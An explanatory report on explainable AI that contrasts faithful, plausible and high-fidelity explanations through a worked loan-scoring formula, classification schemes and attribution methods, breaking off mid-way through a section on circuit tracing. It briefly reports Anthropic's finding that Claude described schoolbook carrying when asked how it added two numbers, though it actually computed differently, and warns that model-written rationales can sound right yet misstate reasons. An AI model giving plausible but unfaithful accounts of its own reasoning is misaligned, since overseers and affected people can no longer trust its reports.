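# Types of explanation in explainable AI, and the trade-off between faithfulness and comprehensibility

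## What it means to explain an AI system's decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation that is good for one recipient, or explainee, can be useless to another. An engineer looking for a fault can work from a printout of internal values that would mean nothing to a customer turned down by a bank. According to Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, the aim for people affected by a system is to enable them to decide for themselves whether the system and its decisions deserve trust. Explanations also help expose errors and biased behaviour, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

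In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The dispute behind *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), began when a mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit too weak. The assessment company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court held that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. A second Austrian court appointed an expert, who asked for the mathematical formula, her value on every factor and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The CJEU held in paragraph 59 of its judgment that neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step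 description is enough by itself, according to *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

A model's output carries no record of the calculation that produced it, and very different calculations can produce the same output. One could ask the programmer how a hand-written program works, but nobody wrote the steps of a model trained on data. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, describes how Claude develops its own strategies during training. These strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word, and they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The model internals are the inputs, the weights (numbers set by training), the intermediate values and the steps by which a model reaches its output.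 An explanation of why the model gave an output is an account of those internals, and for a large model it has to leave most of them out.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose that a lender scores applications with this formula:

score = 3 − 4d − m + 0.2y − 2dm

Here d is the applicant's debt as a share of income, m is the number of missed payments, and y is the number of years with the current employer. The model approves applicants who score zero or above. One applicant has debts equal to half his income (d = 0.5), one missed payment (m = 1) and two years in his job (y = 2). He scores −0.6, so the model rejects him.

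Most of the formula subtracts points for debt and missed payments and adds a few for steady employment. The last term, −2dm, multiplies debt by missed payments, so each increases the penalty for the other. A missed payment lowers a debt-free applicant's score by 1 point and this applicant's by 2. Without the interaction term, his score would be 0.4 and he would get the loan.

### Three ways to explain the refusal

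The lender could show him the sum.

| Part of the formula | Applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 3.0 |
| Debt, −4d | d = 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Missed payments, −m | m = 1 | −1.0 |
| Years with employer, +0.2y | y = 2 | +0.4 |
| Debt and missed payments together, −2dm | d = 0.5, m = 1 | −1.0 |
| Total | | −0.6 |

This is a data and process presentation, an explanation that displays what the model used or computed. Other examples are a trace of the rules that a system applied and a graph of its internal steps. Many presentations consist of attributions, numbers that say how much one input contributed to an output. The −1.0 in the last row before the total is hard to attribute because it depends on two inputs together, the debt and the missed payment. Without the debt, the applicant's score would rise by 3.0, and without the missed payment it would rise by 2.0. Without either,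 it would rise by only 4.0, because the two separate figures both count the shared point. Sun describes the same limit in explanations that score each word of a language model's input. These scores miss the effects of words in combination, so researchers have devised methods that score pairs of words or phrases.

The lender could instead write to him: "We refused your application because you have missed a payment while owing half your income." That is a rationale, a reason for an output stated in ordinary language. It leaves out the weights and his two years in the job, but keeps the combination that led to the refusal. A person or a simple program could write this sentence. A language model can write its own rationales, and its account of why it gave an answer is called a self-explanation. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, looks much like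 a self-explanation. As Sun points out, researchers introduced it mainly to improve the models' answers, and it also came to be used as an explanation. Fluent wording does not show that either kind of text is correct, and Mei and colleagues caution that generated rationales come with no guarantee of being correct.

The lender could also let him ask questions. He asks whether he would have got the loan without the missed payment, and the system answers that he would, with a score of 1.4. He replies that he cannot undo the missed payment and asks what else would help. The system then holds that payment fixed and answers that, with his job unchanged, debts of 40 per cent of income or less would bring his score to zero or above. This is an explanatory dialogue, an exchange in which the system answers the person's questions and later answers depend on earlier ones. He could have worked out both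 answers from the table, but he would have had to do the algebra himself.

One of several ways to classify explanations is by the form in which the recipient gets them. This classification is useful because anyone who must produce an explanation, such as a lender, has to choose its form.

### Faithful, convincing, or right about the output

Any of the three can be false. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated the two. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In the loan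 case, a letter that gave the size of the loan as the reason would seem reasonable to most customers, but it would be wholly unfaithful because the formula doesn't use the size of the loan.

Fidelity is how often a simplified account gives the same outputs as the model, even if it reaches them differently. If the lender published its formula without the interaction term, this shorter formula would match the model exactly for every applicant with no missed payments, because the term is zero for them. If 95 applicants in 100 have never missed a payment, the shorter formula would have a fidelity of at least 95 per cent. But for the man with the missed payment it would give 0.4 and an approval, so it would not explain the decision he is asking about.

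An example from Anthropic shows how plausibility, fidelity and faithfulness differ. Researchers traced how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found several paths working in parallel: one estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation is highly plausible, and its fidelity is excellent, since carrying the 1 gives the same result as Claude on every sum that Claude gets right. But it is not faithful, because the researchers found that Claude had used a different procedure. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such text to copy. The example shows that a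 model can give a correct answer and a sensible account that misdescribes how it got there, though a single sum in one model does not show how often this happens.

It also shows why fidelity does not prove faithfulness. Treating it as proof assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying much of the research. Longhand addition and Claude's parallel paths are a counterexample. Poor fidelity still counts against an explanation, because an explanation whose outputs differ from the model's cannot fully describe the model.

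An accurate explanation can also look wrong. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations of medical AI, gives the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using the patient information in the background of the scan. An explanation that highlighted the background would be accurate, but it would look absurd to a radiologist who expected to see a tumour marked. Anyone who chose explanations by how sensible they look would reject it, even though its absurdity would alert the hospital to the broken classifier.

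*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training language models on human ratings may work against faithful self-explanations. This cause remains a conjecture, but the gap between plausibility and faithfulness is easier to defend. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) observe that these models' explanations can sound plausible and earn high ratings while it remains unclear whether they capture what drove the answer.

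The literature uses "faithfulness" and "fidelity" inconsistently, so it helps to check at each use whether the term refers to the model's process or its outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, notes that many works use "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably. *Evaluating Explainability* uses "fidelity" for what this report calls faithfulness, while *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions.

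Comprehensibility is how well the intended explainee can understand an explanation and reason with it. A plausible explanation may not be comprehensible, because people can find an explanation convincing without being able to use it. Simulatability is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. For example, suppose one reader is told "your debts are too high" and another is also told about the missed payment. If both are asked what the model would decide for the same applicant without the missed payment, the first will probably guess a refusal, while the second has some reason to guess an approval, which is the model's actual decision.

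*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is a reasonable practical requirement, but as a definition it admits some explanations that are unfaithful. For example, a person who learned to add from Claude's description of how it adds would predict Claude's sums very well but would still be wrong about how Claude computes them. Simulatability, like fidelity, concerns the model's outputs, and methods for identifying the process behind those outputs need further assumptions about what happens inside the model.

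### The trade-off as a question

An explanation of a decision can fail because it is too complex to read or because it is untrue. Anthropic reports that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the internal pathways behind a prompt of only tens of words, and that they saw only a fraction of the computation. No loan applicant is going to do that much work. A one-sentence rationale takes five seconds to read but may describe a process that never happened. Whether making an explanation easier to understand also makes it less faithful, and by how much, has to be tested case by case. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests one way to limit the loss, which is to leave some things out and keep what remains accurate. The loan model shows why the omissions need to be chosen carefully. Removing the applicant's years with his employer from the formula changes his score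 to −1.0, which is still a refusal, but removing the interaction term instead turns the refusal into an approval.

Including more in an explanation is not a safe default either. Siegel and colleagues point to an explanation that repeats the whole input, which mentions every factor that mattered but leaves the reader unable to tell which ones those were.

### Readable models and explanation after the fact

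Some models need little or no separate explanation. Anyone comfortable with school algebra can follow the loan formula through every step from the application to the refusal, and those steps are the whole computation. Mei and colleagues put decision trees, which sort cases through a branching series of questions, among the models that people can explain directly, and contrast them with neural networks, which are more flexible and far harder to read. Neural networks are usually explained after the fact, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. The developers build the model without regard to readability, and a separate procedure then produces an account of what it did.

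A well-known procedure of this kind is LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, which fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. In the notation of *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The complicated model is f, and π defines the neighbourhood. L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f there, and Ω measures how complex g is. The sum represents the trade-off by penalising g both for getting the outputs wrong and for being hard to read, but neither term measures whether g is faithful to the process f uses to produce those outputs.

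The loan model gives a simple example of such an account. Near the refused applicant, the best approximation without an interaction term is 4 − 6d − 2m + 0.2y. It gives his exact score, −0.6, and stays exact if only his debt or only his missed payments change, but it becomes inaccurate when both change. For example, someone with debts of 80 per cent of income, no missed payments and two years in the job scores 0.2 in the real model and gets the loan, but the approximation gives −0.4 and a refusal. The weight of 6 on debt does not appear in the lender's formula either. It is the sum of the real weight of 4 and the extra 2 that applies to a person with one missed payment.

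Such losses are one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for readable models over after-the-fact explanations of opaque ones. Jacovi and Goldberg accept the distinction but warn that someone still has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, a component of many language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Some researchers took those weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model will probably never be found, since any explanation approximates and so loses information. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

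Readability is also a matter of degree, and it depends on the reader. If the lender's formula had three hundred interaction terms, it would still be the same kind of model, but nobody could understand it. Even the short formula might be too hard for an applicant who last studied algebra at fifteen, and the lender would have to explain it to him after the fact, although it is readable to others.

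## Choosing a type of explanation for the question asked

The lender could show the applicant the sum, write him a sentence or let him ask questions, but listing these forms does not help the lender choose between them. Researchers have classified explanations for about as long as they have built systems that produce them. Many of their classifications help with the choice because they sort explanations by something other than form.

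### What expert systems could explain

Much of the vocabulary comes from expert systems, programs that reason with rules taken from human specialists. One of the earliest, MYCIN, was developed in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend treatment. When MYCIN asked for information, the user could type WHY to see the rule that needed it. When it reached a conclusion, the user could type HOW to see the rules that led to it.

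*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) lists several things the field had meant by "explanation". The first is MYCIN's display of how and why. In probabilistic systems, the word meant the most probable set of values for some variables. Other systems gave a simple but comprehensible report on the domain and the reasoning, and the most sophisticated allowed an "intelligent" dialogue with the user.

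That list resembles the sequence of presentation, rationale and dialogue, but it is a list of usages. Their actual classification describes every method by three groups of properties:

- Content covers what the system explains (the evidence, its knowledge base or its reasoning), whether the aim is to describe or to make the user understand, whether the account covers a single rule or a whole chain of them, and whether it is causal.
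- Communication covers how the user asks (through a menu, predefined questions or natural language) and whether the answer comes as text, graphics or multimedia.
- Adaptation covers what the system assumes about the user's knowledge, and whether it can adjust the level of detail.

They then divide the methods into two groups, according to whether the system can update its model of the user during the exchange. In this scheme, an explanation's content varies independently of how it is communicated, so the same rule can appear in a diagram, a paragraph or the answer to a question. The division into presentation, rationale and dialogue summarises several schemes of this kind but is rougher than most of them, because "data and process presentation" mainly describes what an explanation contains, while "dialogue" describes only how the person gets it.

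The crudest method in the survey is canned text, in which the programmer writes the answers in advance and the system prints the one that fits. A refusal letter assembled from a list of stock reasons works the same way. The method fails whenever a customer asks a question that nobody foresaw.

Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, considered only the content of explanations and distinguished three kinds of knowledge they can draw on. In his example, a program diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. A reasoning trace gives the program's steps, from the driver's report of spluttering to the rule that connects that symptom with the filter. A strategic explanation gives the plan, which was to check the fuel system first of the three engine subsystems because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. A deep explanation says that a clogged filter stops the engine by keeping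 petrol from reaching the carburettor.

A trace can be complete and accurate and still omit what the user wants to know. Southwick recounts how William Clancey tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules and found that the rules contained no justifications. One rule advised against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. The drug discolours young children's teeth, but no trace could show this reason because the rule did not include it.

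The loan formula has the same gap. The sum is a reasoning trace, and it shows that debt and missed payments together took a point off the applicant's score. He may ask why they should count for more together, but the formula contains only a weight of −2. The lender might reply that people deep in debt have less to fall back on when something goes wrong. That would be a deep explanation, but it is a claim about borrowers. The lender would need evidence about borrowers to support it and should not present it as a step in the model's calculation.

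### Sorting by the question

Lim and Dey, who studied software that responds to its user's situation, sorted explanations by the question a user might ask. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) restates the types and applies them to machine learning generally. Some questions are about the system's state: what inputs it used, what outputs it can give and how certain it is. The others are about how it gets from inputs to outputs, and a reader can answer all of these from the loan formula.

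| Question | Answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Why? | He has missed a payment while owing half his income. |
| Why not an approval? | He fell 0.6 points short. Without the missed payment he would have scored 1.4. |
| What if his debts fell to 45 per cent of income? | He would score −0.3, which is still a refusal. |
| How to get an approval? | He could cut his debts to 40 per cent of income, or stay three more years in his job. |

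Lim and colleagues match the types of explanation to the user's goal. Someone looking for a cause needs "inputs", "why" and "why not" explanations. Someone trying to learn how the system behaves in general needs its certainty and some example cases. Someone who wants to predict or change an outcome needs "what if" and "how to" explanations. They knew of no attribution method that served this last goal, so they called the popularity of attributions a big gap in the research.

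The table of points in the loan example shows why attributions are a poor guide to action. The debt row subtracts 2.0 points for debts of 50 per cent, or 0.4 points for every 10 per cent. The applicant is 0.6 points short, so he would conclude from that row that he has to reduce his debts to 35 per cent, but 40 per cent is enough because paying off debt also reduces the penalty for having both debt and missed payments. The attribution correctly explains the decision, but he has used it to work out how to change the decision.

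The matching is based on theories of how people reason, and users do not always follow it. In Lim and Dey's own later studies, some people who wanted to know how a mobile app would behave in a new situation asked "what if?", while others tried the situation out and then asked "why?" People mostly ask for explanations when something unexpected has happened. This observation, which Lim and colleagues take partly from the psychology of explanation, is more dependable than the matching. The applicant who asks "why was I refused?" had probably hoped to be approved, so he is really asking "why not?"

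A system that only answers "why" leaves many of its users' questions unanswered. Southwick reports that a researcher adapted a list of thirteen question categories to expert systems, and that MYCIN's HOW and WHY commands covered at most three of them. The categories they missed included comparisons ("which is better?") and unmet expectations ("why didn't this happen?").

Explanation Ontology's *Explanation Types* lists fifteen types of explanation, each with a definition and a typical question. It has separate entries for contrastive explanations (why this output and not that one?) and counterfactual ones (what if this input had been different?). It also covers questions that no one could answer from the loan formula, such as whom to contact for a human review. Trace-based explanations and rationales have separate entries, but a rationale also requires a trace of the system's steps, so a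 fluent reason with no record of the calculation behind it would not count as one. The catalogue is most useful as a checklist of questions. It also gives formal, machine-readable definitions, but the web page prints the same one under six of the fifteen types.

Southwick also describes the researcher Stephen Draper's objection to all such lists, which is that the words of a question seldom reveal what the person wants. A commuter who asks "Where does the train leave from?" may want the platform, while a tourist may need to find the station. Draper concluded that classifying questions had little promise. His example supports a weaker conclusion, that one should find out what the asker is trying to do before classifying the question.

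### Sorting by audience, purpose and depth

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, classified AI systems as opaque, interpretable or comprehensible. An opaque system hides how it gets from inputs to outputs. An interpretable system lets the user study the mathematics. A comprehensible system gives words or pictures along with its output, and the user can work out a reason from these even if the mechanism stays hidden. Doran and colleagues say the choice between an interpretable and a comprehensible system depends on the user's background and purpose, and they compare the system to a doctor. The doctor explains a diagnosis to a patient through a few high-level findings, as a comprehensible system would. She can also take colleagues through the technical path from symptoms and test results to the diagnosis, as an interpretable system would.

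They were not satisfied with either, because both leave the user to put the explanation together, and two analysts might arrive at different explanations. They therefore proposed a fourth category, truly explainable systems, in which a reasoning program combines the words with background knowledge to produce a finished argument. This proposal shares a weakness with the deep explanation of the loan. Background knowledge describes the world, so an argument built from it can be sensible without describing how the model reached its output.

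*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts explanations by what would make them succeed. A diagnostic explanation identifies the mechanisms in the model that produced a particular output. An expectation explanation says how the model behaves in general. An explication makes an output understandable to a particular person, and a role explanation justifies using the model for its job. Yao argues for sorting them this way because each purpose calls for changing something different. For example, fixing an output means intervening on the trained model, while helping a customer understand it may only mean changing how it is presented.

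An explanation that succeeds at one of these purposes may fail at the others. Yao uses the analogy of a wrong prescription, where finding the source of the error does not establish whether the person who wrote it was entitled to prescribe, or vice versa. The types also depend on each other, since an explication should rest on an accurate diagnosis of what the model did.

Yao's classification of some methods is questionable. He counts LIME as diagnostic, although it only imitates a model's outputs near one case. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) distinguish more carefully between types of explanation. They class LIME as behavioural because it relates inputs to outputs, and reserve "mechanistic" for methods that try to uncover the model's internal structures.

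Depth is the principle in Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*. Their running example is a self-driving car that has to account for what it did:

- A reactive explanation refers to the immediate inputs: the car did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle.
- A disposition explanation refers to the system's goals or beliefs: the car was keeping to the right lane because its exit was near.
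- A social explanation refers to what the system took others to be thinking: the car slowed because a pedestrian seemed intent on crossing.
- A cultural explanation refers to what others expect of the system: the car had right of way and assumed that the pedestrian expected it to continue.

A conversation can move between the levels, and the person's question determines the level of the answer. At any point, the person can also request a meta-explanation, which describes how the system produced or selected its last explanation. Dazeley and colleagues expect meta-explanations to be accurate because they define them as plain interpretations of that process. But this definition doesn't guarantee that a real system will describe how it produced an explanation any more accurately than it describes how it made a decision. They proposed a conceptual design and did not build the full system.

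Only the reactive level applies to the loan model, because the formula has no goals and no beliefs about the applicant. If he asks "why don't you want to lend to me?", a person at the lender has to answer.

### How language models changed the categories

In 2004 Lacave and Diez named natural language generation as one of the most relevant issues for future research. MYCIN could only translate its rules into stiff English. A language model can now put almost any material into fluent sentences and answer questions about it, which has changed what the older categories of explanation mean.

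*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier classification by form that treats attributions, formal statements of knowledge and natural-language explanations as alternatives. Its own framework instead combines them in three levels, with natural language as a way of delivering the other kinds of explanation. At the first level, algorithms and domain knowledge produce the content, and this level is responsible for the content's fidelity to the model. At the second, users help shape and refine the interpretation. At the third, which the paper calls social, a language model puts the result into words for non-experts.

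As a result, readers can infer much less about an explanation's content from its form than they used to. When a program filled in a sentence template from a rule, the sentence could contain only what the template and the rule supplied. A language model given the applicant's table of points could write that his short time in the job had counted against him, which would sound reasonable but be wrong, because his two years added 0.4 points. The wording layer can introduce a mistake absent from the layer below, and a self-explanation may have no separate layer below to check it against.

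Work on language models has also added technical types of explanation. Dhar and colleagues, who concentrate on text systems, include circuit tracing, which follows a computation through the parts of a network, and sparse autoencoders, which pick out features inside it. They recommend both for developers only. For people affected by a decision, they list only counterfactuals, which describe what would have led to a different result.

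| Scheme | What it sorts by | Categories | Choice it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacave and Diez | Content, form and fit to the user | Properties of content, communication and adaptation | Specifying an explanation in full |
| Southwick | Content | Reasoning trace, strategic, deep | Whether the steps are enough or the person needs a justification |
| Lim and Dey, as restated by Lim and colleagues | Question | Inputs, outputs, certainty, why, why not, what if, how to | Matching an answer to a question |
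| Explanation Ontology | Mainly question and content | Fifteen types | Checking for forgotten questions |
| Doran and colleagues | What the system offers its users | Opaque, interpretable, comprehensible, truly explainable | Choosing a system for an audience |
| Yao | Purpose | Diagnostic, expectation, explication, role | Deciding what would count as success |
| Dazeley and colleagues | Depth of content | Reactive, disposition, social, cultural, plus meta-explanation | Planning follow-up answers |
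| Dhar and colleagues | Audience, then method | Developers, operators, validators, subjects | Matching technical methods to people |
| Bello and colleagues | Stage of production and audience | Algorithmic and domain-based, human-centred, social | Separating the content from its wording |

An explanation can belong to several of these categories at once. Suppose the applicant asks a chatbot what lowered his score most, and it replies that his debt lowered it by 2 points by itself and by another point in combination with the missed payment. This explanation is a dialogue in form and a set of attributions in content, and it answers a why question. Categories within one scheme can also overlap. Lim and colleagues remark that a why-not answer that names the few inputs to change is in effect a how-to answer. Choosing the content and the form separately is therefore better than looking for one correct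 label.

### From the question to the type

Dhar and colleagues design an explanation by deciding who needs it, what it should explain and how to deliver it. If Draper is right about questions, deciding the explanation's purpose should be a separate step, making four in total.

1. Identify the explainee, including what they know about the subject and about the technology. Goals matter more than job titles, and one person can have several roles.
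2. Write down the question in the person's own words.
3. Decide what the answer must allow the person to do.
4. Pick the content that makes this possible, and then the form in which this person can use it.

**The refused applicant** knows his own finances but not the model, and he asks, "Why was I refused?" The third step matters most for him because he could want either to contest the decision or to get a loan later. To contest it, he needs the facts that the lender used and the reason they led to a refusal. A short rationale gives him both, provided that it states the values, such as debts at half his income and one missed payment. If the missed payment turns out to be a bank's mistake, he has grounds for a correction that would get him the loan. If he accepts the facts and wants a loan later, the same rationale is nearly useless to him, and he needs a how-to answer.

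The how-to question has many answers, because the applicant could pay off debt, stay longer in his job or do some of each. Only he knows which of these he can manage, so a dialogue suits this question better than a letter with one suggestion. If the lender can send only a letter, it could list the two simplest options.

**The lender's engineer** knows the technology well and has access to the formula. Suppose the live system scores this applicant at −1.6, but her own calculation gives −0.6. She needs to know where the extra −1.0 comes from so that she can find and repair the fault. For this she needs the data and process presentation, row by row. It shows −2.0 for debt and missed payments together where there should be −1.0, which suggests that the software applies the term twice.

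No rationale would have helped her, because the applicant is refused with or without the fault, and "you have missed a payment while owing half your income" summarizes both calculations equally well. The same fault could still change the decision for someone closer to the threshold than he is.

**The auditor.** An outside auditor, who may know the lending rules better than the mathematics, has to decide whether the lender may go on using the model. She asks whether it puts young applicants at a disadvantage. An explanation of one refusal can't answer that, so she needs the general formula, which is an expectation explanation in Yao's terms, and a way to test her own cases. The formula doesn't include age, but it gives 0.2 points for every year with the same employer. With ten years in his job, the refused applicant would have scored 1.0 and got the loan, but a 22-year-old could hardly have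 worked anywhere that long.

The formula shows the exact size of that effect, but not whether the lender has a good reason to reward long service or who reviews a decision when a customer complains. Those questions need a role explanation, which the lender's managers have to supply. The auditor should also ask how the lender produces its refusal letters and compare a sample of them with the sums. If a language model writes the letters, they may give customers the wrong reasons even if the formula is correct.

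## Showing the data and the process

The lender's engineer found the fault because the display showed the whole formula. Most systems are too large to show in full, so somebody has to decide which steps to record, what to compare the case with and what to leave out. A reader who doesn't know about these decisions can draw false conclusions from correct figures. The risk takes a different form in each of four common displays: a trace of rules, Shapley attributions, a graph of steps inside a language model, and a chain of thought.

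### A trace of rules

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify the organism causing an infection, it looked for rules that could do so, then tried to establish their conditions by using further rules or asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.

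When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN restated the question as it had interpreted it and printed the rule it was trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions were already met. The organism was gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection had also come from outside the hospital, there would be "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

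When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up one goal, to identifying the organism itself, and printed the rule that connected the organism's family to its identity. HOW moved down instead, to the rules and answers behind a conclusion. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it cited a rule that had given 0.8 for that answer and 0.2 for an alternative. When the doctor asked the same question about the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question that the doctor had answered.

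MYCIN could answer in this way because it kept a record of the consultation, called the history tree. For every goal, the tree listed the questions and rules the program had tried and why any rule had failed. The rules combined 60 standard elements, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English, including rules that experts added later. It translated the same rules that it ran, which is a good reason to call the trace faithful, at least as an account of which rules ran.

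The trace began as a tool for programmers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN group, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command to print the current rule as LISP code to help him find faults. At weekly meetings the group realised that printing the same rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's question to a doctor. Randall Davis later expanded the command into WHY and added HOW.

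A doctor could still read too much into the trace, because there was often no medical reason why one question came before another, according to Clancey in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when people had entered the rules. The order of the conditions within a rule could reflect its author's plan for the diagnosis, but MYCIN had no record of that plan. The trace therefore didn't show which parts of a consultation's order were meaningful and which were accidental.

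The weights had a similar problem. One rule gave *E. coli* a weight of 0.4 as the cause of meningitis in certain patients on steroids. Clancey explains that the weights in MYCIN's causal rules generally combined the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment. The program did use 0.4, but a doctor who saw only the number would naturally read it as the strength of the evidence, and could not tell from it how likely the experts thought the diagnosis was.

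### Dividing a score between its inputs

The lender can calculate how much each input moved the loan formula's score, even though the formula has no rules to trace. A widely used method comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. The software package SHAP applies his idea to models, treating the inputs as the members and the output as the winnings.

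The calculation compares the applicant with a reference case, called the baseline. Suppose the lender chooses a customer with no debt, no missed payments and two years in the job (d = 0, m = 0, y = 2). This customer scores 3.4 and the applicant scores −0.6, so the calculation has to divide a fall of 4.0 points among the inputs. Years in the job receives none of the fall, because both people have been in their jobs for two years. The lender changes the other two inputs from the baseline values to the applicant's, one at a time, in both possible orders.

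| Order of the changes | Points from debt | Points from the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Missed payment first | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Average (the Shapley attribution) | −2.5 | −1.5 |

Whichever input changes second brings in the extra point that debt and missed payments cost together. The average gives half of that point to each input. For a model with n inputs, the general formula for the attribution to input i is:

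φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of other inputs that have already changed, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the score at that stage. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i, and the second is the effect of changing i next. The sum runs over every such set. The attributions always add up to the total difference from the baseline, which is −4.0 here.

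The two attributions are correct, but they don't show the joint effect. A lender with the formula 3 − 5d − 1.5m + 0.2y, which has no interaction term, would show this applicant the same −2.5 and −1.5 but would treat other people differently. Someone with debts of 70 per cent of income, no missed payments and two years in the job would score 0.6 with the real formula and get the loan, but only −0.1 with the other formula. A reader who used the attributions to work out how the lender judges debt could therefore predict a refusal where the lender would approve.

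One remedy is to give the joint effect a separate row, as in the lender's own sum. This works well with so few inputs. A model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs of inputs, and most readers would need someone to select the important ones.

The choice of baseline can change the explanation even more. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with a customer who owes 40 per cent of income, has no missed payments and has been in the job for seven years.

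| Baseline | Debt | Missed payment | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debt, no missed payments, two years | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Debts of 40 per cent, no missed payments, seven years | −0.5 | −1.9 | −1.0 | −3.4 |

Debt is the largest factor relative to the first baseline and the smallest relative to the second. The applicant's two years in the job go from having no effect to counting a full point against him, although they add 0.4 in the lender's own sum. Each figure is correct for its comparison. For an auditor worried about young applicants, the problem is that a baseline of two years removes the effect of his short employment from the display, even though the formula still rewards long service. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its baseline, much as "he is 20 centimetres taller" is incomplete without the other person's name.

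Exact calculation also takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. With three inputs there are only eight combinations of baseline and actual values to score, but with 30 there are more than a billion, so software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Some of the combinations describe unusual people, such as a customer with a missed payment but no debt. If the training data included hardly anyone like that, the model's output for them may be erratic, but it still goes into the average.

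Data scientists also misread these displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using either SHAP or a tool for generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. They also surveyed 197 data scientists. The participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study is old by the standards of the field and covers only two tools, so poor chart design may account for some of the mistakes. It is still a strong reason to doubt that technical training alone makes an attribution safe to use, and a loan applicant has less training than the participants.

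### Following the steps inside a language model

An attribution to the words of a prompt would leave out everything that a language model does between reading them and producing its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how researchers at Anthropic display some of those intermediate steps as an attribution graph. Its points, or nodes, include the words of the prompt, concepts active inside the model and possible next words. Its arrows show how strongly one node affects another. The researchers build it in five steps:

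1. They train a more readable substitute, called a transcoder, for the parts of the network that process information at each position in the text. It consists of "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. The training penalises the transcoder for differing from the original parts and for using many features at once.
2. They run one prompt and add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's. They also hold the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, at their values for that prompt.
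3. They calculate each arrow as A = a × w, where a is how active the first feature is and w is the strength of its connection to the second. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, just as the rows in the lender's table add up to the score.
4. They prune the graph by removing the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output.
5. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related features by hand.

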